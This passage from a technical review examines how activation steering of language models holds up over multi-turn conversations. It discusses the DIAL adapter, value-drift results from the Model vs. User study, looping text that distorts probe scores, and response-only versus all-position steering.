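Steering retained 61% of its effect if the unsteered model scored zero at both turns, or 53% if it scored 0.2 at both.

The edit in DIAL is not a fixed vector. A small added network, the adapter, computes a new direction u and a new threshold τ at every prompt and generated position. It then makes the edit

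h′ = h + max(τ − h · u, 0) · u

and rescales the result to a norm between that of the original stream and that of the edited one. If h · u already exceeds τ, the adapter changes nothing. Being active at every token is therefore not the same as pushing equally hard at every token.

The adapter computes u and τ by using the current residual stream as a query to attend to the states of the written instruction and the 16 most recent edited states. Because the number of states does not grow with the conversation, the instruction is not diluted inside the adapter, even if attention to it falls elsewhere in the model. For example, if the instruction has eight tokens and attention is uniform, the instruction receives 8/24, or one third, of the adapter's attention at both turn 2 and turn 10.

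The remaining explanations are hard to distinguish using only the scores. The current residual stream reflects the whole conversation, so the adapter may compute a lower threshold or a less suitable direction in later turns. Alternatively, the edits may stay the same while the layers above respond to them less. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by recording the length of the edit, ‖h′ − h‖, at each turn. If it shrinks along with the concept score, the adapter is steering less strongly.

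Training may contribute to the decline. The adapter was trained on requests paired with instructions, to match the model's own next-token probabilities when the instruction is in the prompt. That training may not carry over to the tenth turn of a conversation. Ordinary steering with a fixed vector cannot fail in this way, so DIAL's result does not imply that it would weaken as much.

### Drift with and without steering

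In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) created ten-turn conversations in which the user sometimes argued against the steered behaviour, unlike the users in the tests above. In one scenario, the user asks whether to leave a stable job for a more independent one. The researchers steered the assistant towards self-direction or security, while a second model played a user who favoured the same value or the opposite one. Other scenarios set universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power.

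After each answer, they processed the conversation again without the vector, to avoid counting the vector itself as part of the effect, and applied a linear probe to the final token. The probe scores each value in standard deviations, and A(t) is the difference between the two scores at turn t. However, they trained the probe on separate labelled texts and did not check it against human judgements of the conversations.

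They report net drift, A(10) − A(1). The unsteered model drifts too, so the change in the steering effect D(t) over the conversation is

D(10) − D(1) = net drift with steering − net drift without steering

for the same kind of user. The correction can be large. When a system prompt told Qwen3-14B to favour self-direction against a user who favoured security, A(t) fell from 2.10 at turn 1 to between 0.1 and 0.4 from turn 2 onwards. The net drift was −1.96, but without the system prompt it was already −1.18. Only 0.78 of the fall was therefore a loss of the prompt's effect.

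The next table shows the changes for contrastive activation addition, calculated by the same subtraction. A positive change means the effect moved further towards the steered value. Each cell gives the result with a user who agrees with the steering, then with one who opposes it. Coherence is a judge's rating from 0 to 100, averaged over the ten turns. Unsteered models scored between 79 and 93.

| Model | Steered towards | Change in effect, turn 1 to 10 | Coherence |
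|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Universalism | +0.49 / +0.93 | 86.0 / 82.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Power | +1.37 / +1.23 | 61.1 / 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Universalism | −0.25 / +0.33 | 24.5 / 23.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Power | +0.31 / +0.13 | 84.8 / 88.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Universalism | −0.15 / +0.05 | 68.1 / 63.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Power | +0.20 / +0.45 | 91.7 / 86.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Self-direction | −0.41 / −0.17 | 87.7 / 86.0 |
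| Qwen3-14B | Security | −1.12 / −0.91 | 25.0 / 21.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-direction | +0.13 / −0.26 | 91.0 / 89.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Security | +0.57 / +0.72 | 28.5 / 28.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Self-direction | −0.12 / −0.13 | 92.5 / 93.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Security | +0.17 / +0.06 | 79.3 / 77.8 |

The effect of activation steering shrank in 9 of the 24 cases. By the same calculation, the effect of system prompts shrank in 19 of 24. This is consistent with Liscio and colleagues' conclusion that behavior drifts back more with prompting than with activation steering.

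Only the rows with coherence above 80 give much evidence about decay. In these rows, the effect grew in all six cases for universalism and power, and shrank in five of six for self-direction, by at most 0.41. The trajectories varied widely between scenarios, so the small changes may be noise. For coherent text, the results do not support a general rule that steering fades over a conversation, or that it never does.

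### Looping that looks like decay or stability

For each model and pair of values, contrastive activation addition left the text coherent when steering in one direction but damaged it in the other. The damaged answers looped until they reached the token limit. Llama-3.1-8B had an average coherence of 28.5, which suggests that the loops began early. If intact answers score about 93 and looping ones about 10, that average corresponds to roughly two intact turns out of ten.

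Looping can raise or lower the probe's score. When steered towards security, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B both produced mostly broken text. Judging by the scores, the steering effect appeared to shrink greatly in Qwen and grow in Llama, but neither result is a measure of the values in a readable answer.

One conversation with Llama-3.1-70B shows how this happens. The experimenters steered towards security while the user argued for independence, so a lower A(t) means more successful steering. A(t) fell from 0.87 at turn 1 to 0.14 at turn 4, where the answer was still readable. At turn 5 the model began repeating "lack of" endlessly, and A(t) jumped back to 0.87, a rise that could be mistaken for the user's argument overcoming the steering.

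Broken text can also make steering seem unusually stable. Liscio and colleagues measured the average change in A(t) between consecutive turns. For contrastive activation addition in Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.13 to 0.20 in the four cases with collapsed text, compared with 0.39 to 0.77 for the other methods. They attribute the small changes to looping, since nearly identical text gets nearly identical scores.

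Raising the coefficient does not fix a weak effect in such cases. When Llama-3.1-8B was steered towards security and the user agreed, raising the coefficient from 3 to 4 to 5 lowered coherence from 90.3 to 28.5 to 11.6. The average alignment score barely changed between coefficients of 4 and 5, going from −0.33 to −0.35.

Reducing the steering strength when the model already shows the behaviour helps, but only partly. Liscio and colleagues tested a rule that multiplies the coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, which falls as the residual stream aligns with the vector. In the case above, the rule raised coherence from 28.5 to 74.1 at a coefficient of 4. At 5, coherence with the rule was only 40.5, so the rule delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The target and mirror methods of Herbster and colleagues also edit less where less is needed, and the quality of their text held up over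 ten turns.

Vitenko similarly found that the effect of steering in long answers depends on the vector's direction. Reversing the vector at a quarter of its usual strength raised the average number of doubt paragraphs from 28.7 to 53.2, with little change in accuracy. At full strength, 55% of answers with the reversed vector ran to the token limit, compared with 0.75% of unsteered answers.

### How edits build up across turns

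The text in the compassion test got steadily worse even though the push at each token does not grow with a fixed coefficient, so something else must accumulate. Edited keys and values remain in the cache, and Vitenko cites research in which edits at every token made the output incoherent for this reason. The text also accumulates, and the next answer may continue a pattern of repeated phrases from the previous one.

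The fraction of steered positions cannot explain a slow build-up, because it is constant under all-position steering and levels off within a few turns under response-only steering. Suppose each user message has 50 tokens and each answer has 150. Under response-only steering, the steered share of earlier tokens is 0% at the start of the first answer, 60% (150 of 250) at the start of the second, and 73% (1,350 of 1,850) at the start of the tenth.

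Herbster and colleagues did not test whether the cache or the text caused the repetition. One test would be to rebuild the cache without steering after turn 9, then let the steered model write turn 10. If the repetition remained, the text would be enough to sustain it.

### The influence of unsteered context and of the user

In the example above, the unsteered share of the context falls from 40% to 27% under response-only steering, so adding user messages would not by itself make a behaviour fade.

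However, the content of the unsteered context can matter a great deal. Herbster and colleagues compared response-only with all-position steering in single answers by Llama-3.3-70B, using scores from 0 to 100.

| Behaviour and method | Hostile system prompt, no steering | Response-only | All-position | Aligned system prompt, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, fixed coefficient | 24 | 38 | 75 | 93 |
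| Honesty, target method | 24 | 42 | 77 | 93 |
| Honesty, mirror method | 24 | 42 | 62 | 93 |
| Compassion, fixed coefficient | 25 | 62 | 78 | 81 |
| Compassion, target method | 25 | 62 | 75 | 81 |
| Compassion, mirror method | 25 | 62 | 71 | 81 |

With a fixed coefficient, response-only steering closed 20% of the gap in honesty, compared with 74% for all-position steering. For compassion, the figures were 66% and 95%. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the hostile instruction before the model starts to write. Their multi-turn tests used all-position steering, which may be one reason the steered behaviour lasted across turns. Response-only steering would have left the instruction to be dishonest intact in every turn.

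The content of user messages can also change the behaviour. In the compassion test, the user was in distress, which was itself a reason for the assistant to show sympathy. In *Model vs. User*, the unsteered assistant usually moved towards the value the user favoured. When the user favoured one value and the steering or system prompt promoted the opposing one, the value the model already preferred prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. A behaviour may therefore weaken because the user keeps arguing against it, even if the steering is as strong as before.

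The effect can also take several turns to appear. In another conversation with Llama-3.1-70B, the experimenters steered towards self-direction while the user worried about security. The assistant followed the user at first, scoring −0.50 and −0.31 at turns 2 and 3. By turns 6 and 7 it described independence favourably and scored 1.58 and 1.38, so a three-turn test would have missed the effect.

Finally, the behaviours differ in how much of the answer the vector has to affect. To suppress doubt, it only has to change a word choice at a paragraph break, where Vitenko applies it. A Shakespearean style has to show throughout the answer, and a graded score falls as soon as some sentences become plain. The same weakening of the steering effect could therefore leave the count of doubt paragraphs near zero but noticeably lower the style score.
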